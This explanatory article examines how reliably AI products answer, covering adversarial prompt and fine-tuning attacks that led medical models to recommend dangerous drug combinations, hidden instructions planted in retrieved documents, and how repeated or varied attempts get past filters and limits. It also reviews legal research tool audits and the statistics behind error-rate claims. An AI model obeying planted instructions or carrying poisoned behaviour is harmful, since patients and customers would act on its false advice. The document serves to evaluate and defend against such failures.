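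In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used real patients' notes and replaced the normal prompt with a malicious one. GPT-4o recommended a dangerous combination of drugs for 1 per cent of patients under the normal prompt and 61 per cent under the malicious one. The table shows these results beside those of Lee and colleagues.

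| Experiment and unsafe result | Ordinary input | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: unsafe recommendation, three small models | 4 of 108 | 102 of 108 |
| Lee and colleagues: thalidomide in pregnancy, three larger models | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Yang and colleagues: dangerous drug combination, GPT-4o | 1.0% | 61.2% |
| Yang and colleagues: dangerous drug combination, GPT-4 | 0.5% | 80.6% |
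| Yang and colleagues: dangerous drug combination, Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 86.0% |

Yang and colleagues also trained copies of GPT-4o on harmful examples, as a malicious insider or a careless data supplier might. One copy recommended dangerous combinations for 60 per cent of patients. It scored 80.2 per cent on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and a copy trained on clean examples scored 80.8 per cent, so a buyer comparing the scores would have had no reason to suspect either copy.

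Newer models were not consistently safer in these tests. Yang and colleagues found Llama 3.3 more susceptible than the older Llama 2 models. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compared seven models and found that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o were best at diagnosis and at analysing medical records. But all seven were substantially vulnerable to a simulated attack that asked them for medical disinformation.

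The model makers have since replaced most of these models, and the figures may be much too high or too low for their successors. GPT-5's response to the cautionary prompt shows how quickly newer models can improve at handling one kind of false input, but OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra and instructions in files suggests that injections remain a problem. Vendors and critics both need results for the current product to support a claim about whether it resists injections.

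### Why a low average sets no ceiling

An average error rate describes what happens when questions arrive in their usual proportions. A product may err on only 1 per cent of ordinary customers' questions, but an attacker can search for a type of question that it always gets wrong. If the attacker finds one and asks nothing else, the product will err 100 per cent of the time, however rarely ordinary customers ask that type of question.

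An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. In general, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success per attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
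| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With a 1% failure rate, an ordinary customer who asks 100 questions gets about 99 good answers and one bad one, which they may notice. An attacker who makes 100 attempts discards the 99 or so that fail and uses the one that succeeds.

Real attempts are rarely independent. In the study of safety reminders, the models gave the same category of response in all ten runs for about 80 per cent of the groups. In an extreme case, where 1 per cent of hostile messages always work and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen message 100 times would have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while sending 100 different ones would have about a 63 per cent chance. Low temperature may stop an attacker who keeps repeating the same message, but not one who varies it. An attacker who learns from each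 failure could do better than 63 per cent.

An attacker who plants text once can get repeated attempts without further effort. If the supplier's manual in the kitchen shop's collection contains a hidden instruction, the product processes that instruction every time a customer's question retrieves the page, so a hundred such questions about the coffee machine give the attacker a hundred attempts.

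### Limits on what the product can do

Vendors reasonably reply that a product's safety need not depend on the model's obedience. The shop can require staff approval before the assistant issues refunds or changes orders. A hidden instruction might then cause the model to attempt a refund, but the software would not carry it out without that approval. The shop can also lock an account after five suspicious messages. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, this would reduce the attacker's overall chance from 63 to about 5 per cent, unless the attacker opened more accounts.

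The Taiwanese hospitals used this kind of limit when they stopped giving the model vital signs. A model can't misreport a temperature it never handles, however hostile the prompt. Little is lost, because nurses need the recorded figure, not a paraphrase.

Some limits check the model's output instead. The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* summarises patients' data in three sentences. Its prompt tells the model to add nothing to the supplied figures, and the developers set the sampling temperature to 0.2, citing consistency. The software then rejects any summary with a number it cannot trace to the input. The developers write that this "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". If a patient's temperature had fallen from 39 to 37 degrees, the filter would reject a summary that gave it as 40, but it could pass one that said it had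 risen from 37 to 39.

In the experiment with procedure codes, software could have caught a little over half of GPT-5's hallucinated codes by checking them against the official list, because those codes did not exist. The rest were real codes that the model had misapplied, so this check would have missed them.

A filter that relies on a second model gives no firm limit on what gets through. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, an AI agent, on simulated patients and used a Llama 4 model to screen its output for invented patient statements and measurements. The filter blocked 532 of the agent's 728 hallucinations (73 per cent), and the other 196 affected the diagnosis in 70 per cent of the scenarios. A modified version with additional tools produced fewer hallucinations, and the filter blocked 80 per cent of them, but the rest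 still affected 36 per cent of the scenarios. These errors were accidental, and an attacker could look for ones that the filter misses.

Limits on actions give the least protection when the words cause the harm. The models in Lee and colleagues' experiment could not prescribe anything, but a pregnant patient might have followed their advice. A hospital could send all advice about medicines in pregnancy to a pharmacist, but the service would be slower and more expensive. The kitchen shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can easily stop its assistant from paying a refund, but stopping it from promising one is much harder, as Air Canada found with its chatbot's discount.

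## Independent audits of products on sale

In most of the experiments on temperature and instructions, researchers chose the settings themselves. When a law firm subscribes to a research tool, someone else has chosen the settings, and the firm can't see most of them. An independent auditor therefore tests the product as a customer would use it, typing in questions and then grading the answers. The grades reflect everything that shaped the answers, including the model, the search software, the hidden system prompt and the temperature setting.

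An auditor who finds an error usually can't tell which setting caused it, because only the vendor can change one setting and repeat the question. *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study, tested legal research tools without information about how their search software chose passages for the model, or whether the model chose its tokens at random. An audit can show how accurate a product's answers are, but not whether a low temperature makes them more accurate.

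### How the Stanford team tested the legal tools

Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and four colleagues tested three products in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' AI-Assisted Research, which is part of Westlaw, search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. The team also asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

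The team registered its 202 questions with a public archive on 22 March 2024, when it had run only one of them. This kept the researchers from dropping questions that the tools answered well. They reworded a few questions after registration, but leaving those out would lower the legal tools' hallucination rates by only one or two percentage points.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary for general readers, describes a tool that agreed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, and explained the dissent by her views on international copyright. In fact she joined the majority. This is one of the best-known examples, but the team left it out of the results because it had asked that question before registering the others.

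| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case from 1994? |

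Graders marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false information (incorrect) or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it (misgrounded). An accurate answer was correct and had valid citations, while an incomplete one either declined the question or gave no citations for its main points. A fourth grader, who had only the written instructions, marked 48 answers again and agreed with the original verdict on about 85 per cent of them.

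| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | 95% confidence interval for hallucination | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 12–22% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 27–39% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | 12–22% | about 45% |

The confidence interval shows how far luck in the choice of questions could have moved each rate. For a measured rate p and n questions, it is roughly

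p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Lexis+ AI, p is 0.17 and n is 202, which gives 17 per cent plus or minus 5 points. The intervals for Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool do not overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. But the formula assumes that the 202 questions are a random sample of the questions that matter, and it does not account for disagreement among graders.

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers. When it did give a complete answer, it hallucinated nearly half the time.

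GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions, with an interval of 36 to 50 per cent. The legal tools did better, but the comparison somewhat favoured them. GPT-4 had no sources to consult, and the team told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined. When the team looked only at direct answers, Lexis+ AI was the only tool with a clear advantage over GPT-4, and neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy.

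### A real case and a false answer

In one response, Lexis+ AI stated that a new section of Missouri law made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. It cited *Byrd v. State*, a real case that discusses this law, but did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case.

The search had found a highly relevant court opinion. The opinion described the law before ruling on it, and the model repeated that description as though the law were still in force. Software that checked whether the answer matched a passage in the opinion might have approved the answer. A lawyer would have had to read as far as the court's decision to find the mistake.

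The products list the documents they retrieve, so the team could make an informed guess at the causes of many errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 per cent of the Westlaw tool's. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant case, contributed to 28 and 61 per cent respectively. If those judgements are right, better search software would have helped LexisNexis more than Thomson Reuters. The team could not confirm the causes because it never saw exactly which text each model received.

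The researchers also noticed that the Westlaw tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. They suspected that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any case that Westlaw flagged as bad law. This would keep lawyers from citing those cases, but it would also remove the citation from the statements that most needed checking. Testing the underlying model on its own would not have revealed this problem.

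Answer length may explain part of the gap between the hallucination rates of Lexis+ AI (17 per cent) and the Westlaw tool (33 per cent). The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. If equal lengths of text carried the same independent risk of a false statement, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise to about 26 per cent at 350 words, which would account for roughly half the gap.

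### The vendors' objections

The first version of the team's study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that the team had used the product for research it was not meant to do. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) raised a related complaint that the team had quoted Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters as saying that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", without acknowledging that he meant the Westlaw tool, which the team had not tested.

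These criticisms of the comparison were fair, but Thomson Reuters was partly responsible because it had refused the team access to the Westlaw tool three times. The company granted access after the first version appeared, and the team ran its questions on the tool between 23 and 27 May. The Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of the product that Thomson Reuters had said was the wrong one to test.

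Jeff Pfeifer pointed to the lower rate in LexisNexis's own data and told Law360, a LexisNexis company, that the researchers had not contacted LexisNexis (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). Within days, LexisNexis (2024) quoted the study in its marketing, including the finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated "more than twice as often" when it gave a responsive answer.

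Dahn blamed unusual questions for the gap between the Westlaw result and his company's figure of 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers accept part of this. They chose hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, and say their rates are not an unbiased estimate of how often the tools go wrong on customers' actual questions, which only the vendors know.

Unusual questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. Legal Tech News, in an article reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, connected Dahn's remarks with questions intended to trick the tools. But the products were most accurate on the false-premise questions, and the team attributed none of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations to agreeing with a mistaken user. Factual recall questions, on matters such as the year of a decision, may well be rare in practice.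 Yet even if the tool had hallucinated on all 30 of them, it would still have hallucinated on about 37 of the other 172 questions, or more than 21 per cent.

The Stanford team and Thomson Reuters may also have graded answers differently. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, describes three kinds of error, including a correct answer with a reference that does not support it. He considers the risk from these low because a lawyer who reads the source will notice the problem. The Stanford team counted them as hallucinations. Thomson Reuters has not said whether such answers passed or failed in the tests behind its 90 per cent figure.

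To settle the dispute, each vendor would have to publish a random sample of its customers' questions with the answers, the grades and the graders' instructions. It would also have to give the product version, the date and the number of questions the product declined. Lawyers' questions are often confidential, so an outside auditor might have to draw and grade the sample in private and publish only the totals.

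An easier first step would be for Thomson Reuters to have its own graders mark the Westlaw answers that the Stanford team has already published, using the company's rules. The team has released half of its questions, along with the tools' answers and its own grades. If the company's graders passed about 90 per cent of the Westlaw answers, the disagreement would be mainly about grading. If they passed about 42 per cent, it would be about which questions to ask.

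Dahn also argues that the exact rate matters less than critics suppose, since lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1 per cent contained errors. That is true of any single answer, but the rate still determines how many errors lawyers have to catch. By August 2024, customers had asked the Westlaw tool more than 1.5 million questions. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate, compared with 15,000 at 99 per cent.

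### Audits since 2025

The most detailed later audit is *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It tested the legal research products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT using web search. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their everyday work, with reference answers, and Vals AI later discarded one faulty question. It collected the products' answers in July 2025. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions without generative AI.

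At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing where it came from, scoring accuracy, source quality and presentation separately. The legal products scored 78 to 81 per cent for accuracy and ChatGPT 80 per cent. With about 200 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The legal products did better on sources, by an average of 6 points. All but one participant did much worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

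Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80 per cent does not show how many answers were fully right. It could mean that four answers in five earned full marks and the rest earned none, or that every answer lost a fifth of its marks. A low mark also need not indicate a false statement. Vals AI thinks the human lawyers lost marks because their shorter answers left things out.

Vendors can use such results selectively. In a press release, Alexi compared its 80 per cent accuracy with the lawyers' 71 per cent and said that ChatGPT's non-response rate was four times its own. ChatGPT was also 80 per cent accurate, and it had eight non-responses to Alexi's two. ChatGPT often answered from memory after failing to find a document, and some of those answers earned partial credit.

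LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students legal tasks in late 2024. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, did better legal analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial measured the errors left in the students' finished work, so it gives some support to Dahn's view that errors do less harm when a trained person uses the tool.

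LLRX also describes tests that Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues ran on assistants that answer questions about documents, including Google's NotebookLM and Microsoft's Copilot. When a question wrongly assumed that a document contained some obligation, most of the tools accepted the assumption, and only specialised ones pointed out that the obligation was not there. If someone had blacked out a figure such as a liability cap, the tools made one up. The legal research tools in the Stanford study handled false premises much better, so results for one kind of product may not hold for another.

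*Evaluating AI in Legal Operations* (Munir et al., 2025) compared Lexis+ AI with ChatGPT-4, Copilot, DeepSeek and Llama 3. Lexis+ AI did best, as it had in the Stanford study, but all five hallucinated.

Errors have probably become less frequent since the Stanford tests, but none of these audits measures the change. The accuracy figures of 42 and 65 per cent in 2024 and about 80 per cent in 2025 are for different products, and the 2025 questions were closer to routine work. Vals AI also told each product which jurisdiction's law to search and scored sources separately, whereas the Stanford team required both a correct answer and valid citations. Measuring the change would require testing the current versions of Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool on questions like the Stanford team's and grading the answers by the same rules.

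### Who gives permission for the test

Vendors have considerable control over whether anyone can audit their products. When the Stanford team ran its tests, the LexisNexis terms of service prohibited automated access, so the researchers pasted each question into the chat window by hand. They say they asked only 202 questions because access was limited and the answers took work to grade. Start-ups such as Harvey restricted access even more tightly, and the team tested none of their products.

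Vals AI avoids these obstacles by testing only products whose vendors agree. Vendors can also withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably make legal research products look better than they are. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

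Testers have legitimate reasons to involve vendors. Vals AI checked with each vendor that its connection to the product worked, which made it less likely that a technical fault would count as a wrong answer. Thomson Reuters went further in a statement that Price reprinted on the library news site infoDOCKET, saying that testers should establish benchmarks and definitions in partnership with people in the industry. Vendors can help testers understand what a product is for, but they should not be able to veto what counts as an error. Vals AI could keep its consent rule and still publish the names of vendors that withdrew after seeing their scores.

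### How quickly the results expire

The Stanford team noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during testing, but could not tell whether the cause was a new model or LexisNexis's own engineering. The team finished testing Lexis+ AI in April 2024, and LexisNexis later released what it called a second generation of the product. When the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the paper in April 2025, the results described software that was a year old.

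LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the study with caution because it predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the version of Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel released that August. The Vals AI results are newer, but they describe products as of July 2025, before any of the three legal ones had added the longer automated searches known as Deep Research.

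A model maker can also make an audit out of date in a day, as Google did when it redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a newer model. The new model may well be better on average, but a buyer can't assume that every type of error becomes rarer with each upgrade. For example, GPT-5 adopted invented medical details more often than GPT-4o when it had no cautionary prompt.

Changes in the law can make an audit out of date even if the software stays the same. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A tool that correctly applied *Chevron* during the Stanford tests in May would have been wrong to apply it a month later. LLRX reports that OpenAI's o3 made this mistake in a law school exam because its training data ended in May 2024. A tool that searches an up-to-date database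 is more likely to avoid the mistake, but only if the search finds the new decision and the model follows it.

An old audit is still good evidence about the claims vendors were making at the time. The Stanford team showed that in spring 2024 products with retrieval still hallucinated often, whatever their vendors promised. A vendor can reasonably say that its current product is better, but it needs results for that product to support the claim, because an audit being out of date doesn't show that the product has improved.

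Old audits also help auditors decide which errors to check for. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer whose briefs had been prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The briefs cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One lawyer's filings can't establish an error rate, but the mistakes resemble those the Stanford team found two years earlier, when real citations accompanied statements they did not support.

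Anyone who repeats the Stanford study will need some new questions. The team kept half of its questions unpublished so that future models could not learn the answers in training, but it had typed all 202 into the vendors' websites, so LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters could have kept them. A vendor that corrected its answers to those questions would raise its score without necessarily improving the product, and an auditor using only the old questions could not tell the difference.

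## How much testing a stated error rate needs

A vendor must grade a minimum number of answers to support a claim about an error rate. When a vendor says that fewer than 1 per cent of a product's answers are wrong, a buyer can calculate that minimum and discount the claim if the vendor graded fewer.

### From a rate to a number of answers

Suppose a tester draws n answers at random, grades them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

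(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who grades 100 answers and finds no errors can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. Supporting a claim of "under 1 per cent" at the same confidence takes 299 answers without errors. Pieces Technologies claimed a severe hallucination rate of fewer than 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 error-free answers to support. Grading them at three minutes each would take one person 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

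If one error occurs during testing, the amount of testing required rises by more than half. The tester has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none, which changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.74.

| Errors found | Answers needed for "under 1%" | Answers needed for "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 630,000 |
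| 3 | 773 | about 775,000 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 1,051,000 |

These figures assume that graders notice every error. If they catch only 80 per cent, a product with a true error rate of 1 per cent appears to have a rate of 0.8 per cent. The tester therefore has to divide the required number of clean answers by 0.8, which gives about 375 for the first claim and 375,000 for the second.

### Errors per what?

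A long answer contains many statements that could be wrong, so a product's error rate per statement is much lower than its error rate per answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined a GPT-5 system's answers to 149 questions about the EU's data protection law. The answers averaged 18 factual claims each. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 1.5 per cent of the claims were hallucinations or that 20.1 per cent of the answers contained at least one.

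The choice of unit matters just as much for very low rates. If "1 in 100,000" referred to sentences and each hospital summary had 20, about one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error.

Refusals can change the rate even more. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that used the same search software to answer questions people had typed into Google. Each model got about 24 per cent right, but they declined very different numbers of questions. The error rates below follow from those figures.

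| Model | Questions declined | Error rate if refusals count as errors | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 3% | 76% | 73% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 76% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36% | 76% | 40% | 62% |

All these error rates are probably too high, because an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Even so, the three models' rates look identical in one column and differ widely in the next.

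The rule of three also requires independent answers. A tester who runs 30 questions ten times each has 300 answers, but if the product gets each question consistently right or consistently wrong, the repeat runs add no information. Finding no errors then shows only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. The sample can include the same question from different customers, provided the tester draws customers' questions at random.

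Severe errors may be especially likely to cluster on the same questions. In Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic test, the correlation between the five models' answers to the same question was 0.83 for clinically consequential errors and only 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. Part of this clustering came from the grading rules, which allowed the main type of serious error only on questions containing an invented detail. Still, someone testing for severe errors should spend the budget on more questions rather than more runs of the same ones.

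### What counts as severe

The orthodontic audit, published in September 2026, also shows how much a rate can change with the definition used. Every row of this table covers the same 500 answers.

| What counts as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any hallucination, including citations that the checking software failed to look up | 89.8% |
| Any hallucination, excluding those citations | 74.2% |
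| Any hallucination or unhedged answer to a false premise, except citation errors alone | 43.6% |
| Clinically consequential errors plus invented devices | 24.8% |
| Clinically consequential errors, as Allaf and Ozcan define them | 13.0% |
| Invented treatment protocols only | 11.4% |

Citations account for most of the gap between the top and bottom rows. In the top row, an answer with sound advice and one untraceable reference counts as a hallucination, as does an answer that recommends a treatment that does not exist. Citations also drove the ranking of the models. Llama 3.3 gave about 11 citations per answer and hallucinated in every answer, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3 and hallucinated in 73 per cent of answers. Their rates of clinically consequential error were much closer, at 16 and 10 per cent.

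A dentist choosing a tool probably cares most about the 13 per cent. But Allaf and Ozcan drew the line between the tiers themselves, and no outside clinician rated the individual answers. They put invented devices in a lower tier because trying to order one wastes time without changing the treatment, although a dentist who planned a treatment around such a device might disagree. A vendor who advertises a rate of "severe" errors should therefore publish the definition and the total for all errors. Otherwise the vendor could lower the rate by reclassifying errors instead of improving the answers.

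### Who grades the answers

People often disagree about whether an answer contains a hallucination. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), agreement between annotators was 0.46, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers chose examples likely to contain hallucinations, which may have made the task harder. Graders can also miss errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people re-examine summaries on which language models disagreed with the existing labels. They judged that 83 per cent of these summaries in one collection and 73 per cent in another contained a hallucination.

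Because human grading is slow, many testers use a second language model as a judge. These judges vary greatly in accuracy. Von Däniken and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and it passed 32 to 43 per cent of wrong answers, so systems that were right 21 per cent of the time appeared right 52 to 57 per cent of the time. Some of those "wrong" answers may have been correct but worded differently, since the exact-match rule applied here too. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini did much better, disagreeing with human labels on only 4.7 per cent of answers. It missed fewer than 1 in 200 errors but marked 8.5 per cent of correct answers wrong.

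Even that judge would badly misstate a low error rate. If a product made errors in 1 per cent of its answers, the judge would flag about 9.4 per cent of them, and roughly nine out of ten flags would be false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction, which in terms of errors is

e = (f − a)/(c − a)

Here e is the true error rate, f is the share of answers the judge flags, c is the share of wrong answers it catches, and a is the share of correct answers it wrongly flags. With f = 0.094, c = 0.995 and a = 0.085, the formula gives the true error rate of 1 per cent.

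The tester has to estimate c and a from answers that people have also graded, and small mistakes in those estimates matter when e is low. If people had graded 1,000 correct answers to estimate a, the corrected error rate would still be uncertain by nearly 2 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to support "under 1 per cent". Having the judge grade more answers wouldn't remove this uncertainty. When von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 automated grades to 200 human ones, the interval for the share of right answers narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

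A panel of model judges does not provide independent checks either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that leading models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.42, about the same as between different Gemini models.

A judge that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. In *LegalScope* (2026), automatic scores had a correlation of 0.91 with human reviewers' scores on law exam questions but only 0.31 on real cases, although the second figure covers just ten prompts. A support assistant's documents can also go out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges detected this kind of fault when the record of current documents had gaps. In the standard format, none of the four models caught more than 9 of 24 such faults for the right reason.

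Automated judges are more useful for deciding which answers people should read. If GPT-5 mini's results held for a hospital product, it would flag about 25,500 of 300,000 answers for people to check. They would also need to read a random sample of the answers it passed, to estimate how many errors it missed. The catch rate needs its own margin of error. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a judge of computer code caught 93 per cent of hallucinations, but there were only about 45, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82 per cent.

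### What the figure covers

A limit from the rule of three, like any measured rate, holds only for the version, settings and mix of questions tested. Even the software that runs the model can matter. Roig found that DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers 14.4 per cent of the time on one type of server and 6 to 8 per cent on another, with the same prompts. Roig thought the most likely cause was that the two used versions of the serving software about two months apart.

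The mix of questions matters too, as the false-premise questions in the orthodontic audit showed. A vendor's figure applies to a buyer only if the buyer's customers ask similar questions in similar proportions, and it doesn't cover attackers.

### Guarantees from conformal prediction

A vendor can also aim for a target by withholding doubtful statements. The statistical method for this is conformal prediction, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted to factual claims. Software splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. People grade the claims in answers to n calibration questions. For each question, the software finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. It then sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and, for a permitted failure rate α, uses the one in position

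k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

New answers keep only the claims that reach this cut-off. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new answer is correct. The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions. The cut-off it needs is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it falls at or below position k with probability k/(n + 1).

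The guarantee requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1). A 99 per cent target therefore needs at least 99 graded questions, and a target of 1 failure in 100,000 needs at least 99,999. These numbers are lower than those from the rule of three because the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a vendor might have drawn. A vendor with an unlucky set could get a cut-off that is too low.

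Mohri and Hashimoto used the method to raise the share of biographies written by GPT-4 that had no false claims from 30 to 80 per cent, while keeping most of the claims. Higher targets required removing many more claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, on 60 questions from Google searches.

| Target | Questions that still got an answer | Of those answers, fully supported | Blank or fully supported |
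|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | about 83% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | about 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | about 98% |

The guarantee applies to the last column, where blank answers count as successes because they contain no false claims. At the 95 per cent target, a vendor could report 98 per cent reliability for a product that left 83 of every 100 questions unanswered and got about 2 of the other 17 at least partly wrong. On trivia questions, 51 per cent still got an answer. GPT-6 Luna also graded its own claims, so "supported" means only that the model graded a claim as supported.

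The guarantee fails if the calibration questions and answers differ from those the product later handles. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a filter on GPT-4's claims and then applied it to a smaller model's answers. Accuracy could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including enough false claims in the calibration data restored accuracy but left many more answers blank.

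A change of settings can break the guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested a version of the method that returns a list of possible answers to a multiple-choice question and aims to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. On one test, the lists from eight small models included the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time on average when calibration used the same settings as the final product. When calibration used a different temperature or numerical precision, the average was 63.9 per cent, and it fell to 50.8 per cent for the worst combination. Other tests showed smaller effects or the opposite effect. Temperature matters because it changes the probabilities that the method compares with the cut-off.

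### A test plan for a support assistant

Suppose the kitchen shop's vendor claims that under 1 per cent of the assistant's answers are wrong. Before the test, the shop and the vendor agree on what this means. An answer is wrong if it contains any statement that a customer could act on and that the shop's current documents contradict or do not support. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. Refusals don't count as errors, but the assistant fails the test if it declines more than one in ten of the questions that the documents answer.

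The shop draws questions at random from the past three months, at most one from each conversation, and puts them to the finished product until it has 1,200 answers. Getting 299 answers without an error would be enough to support the claim, but a vendor whose product had a true error rate of 0.2 per cent would pass that test only 55 per cent of the time. The shop also asks 100 questions about products it doesn't sell and reports those results separately.

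**Grading.** Two staff members separately grade every answer with the documents open, and a manager checks each answer that either of them flags. To measure how many errors the graders miss, the shop mixes in 100 answers altered to include a realistic mistake, such as a thirty-day return period for opened goods. If the graders catch 95 of these, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least about 90 per cent of such errors.

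The shop accepts the claim if the graders find no more than five wrong answers among the 1,200. With five, the upper limit is 10.5/1,200, or 0.88 per cent, and dividing by 0.9 to allow for errors the graders miss gives 0.97 per cent. Six would give 1.1 per cent and fail. Because the result combines two 95 per cent limits, the overall confidence may be as low as 90 per cent. If the graders caught every error, a product with a true error rate of 0.2 per cent would pass about 96 per cent of the time, but one at 0.5 per cent would fail more than half the time, so its vendor should ask for a larger sample. A vendor who fails may fix the product and try again on new questions, but only a limited number of times, because a bad product with a 5 per cent chance of passing each test has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

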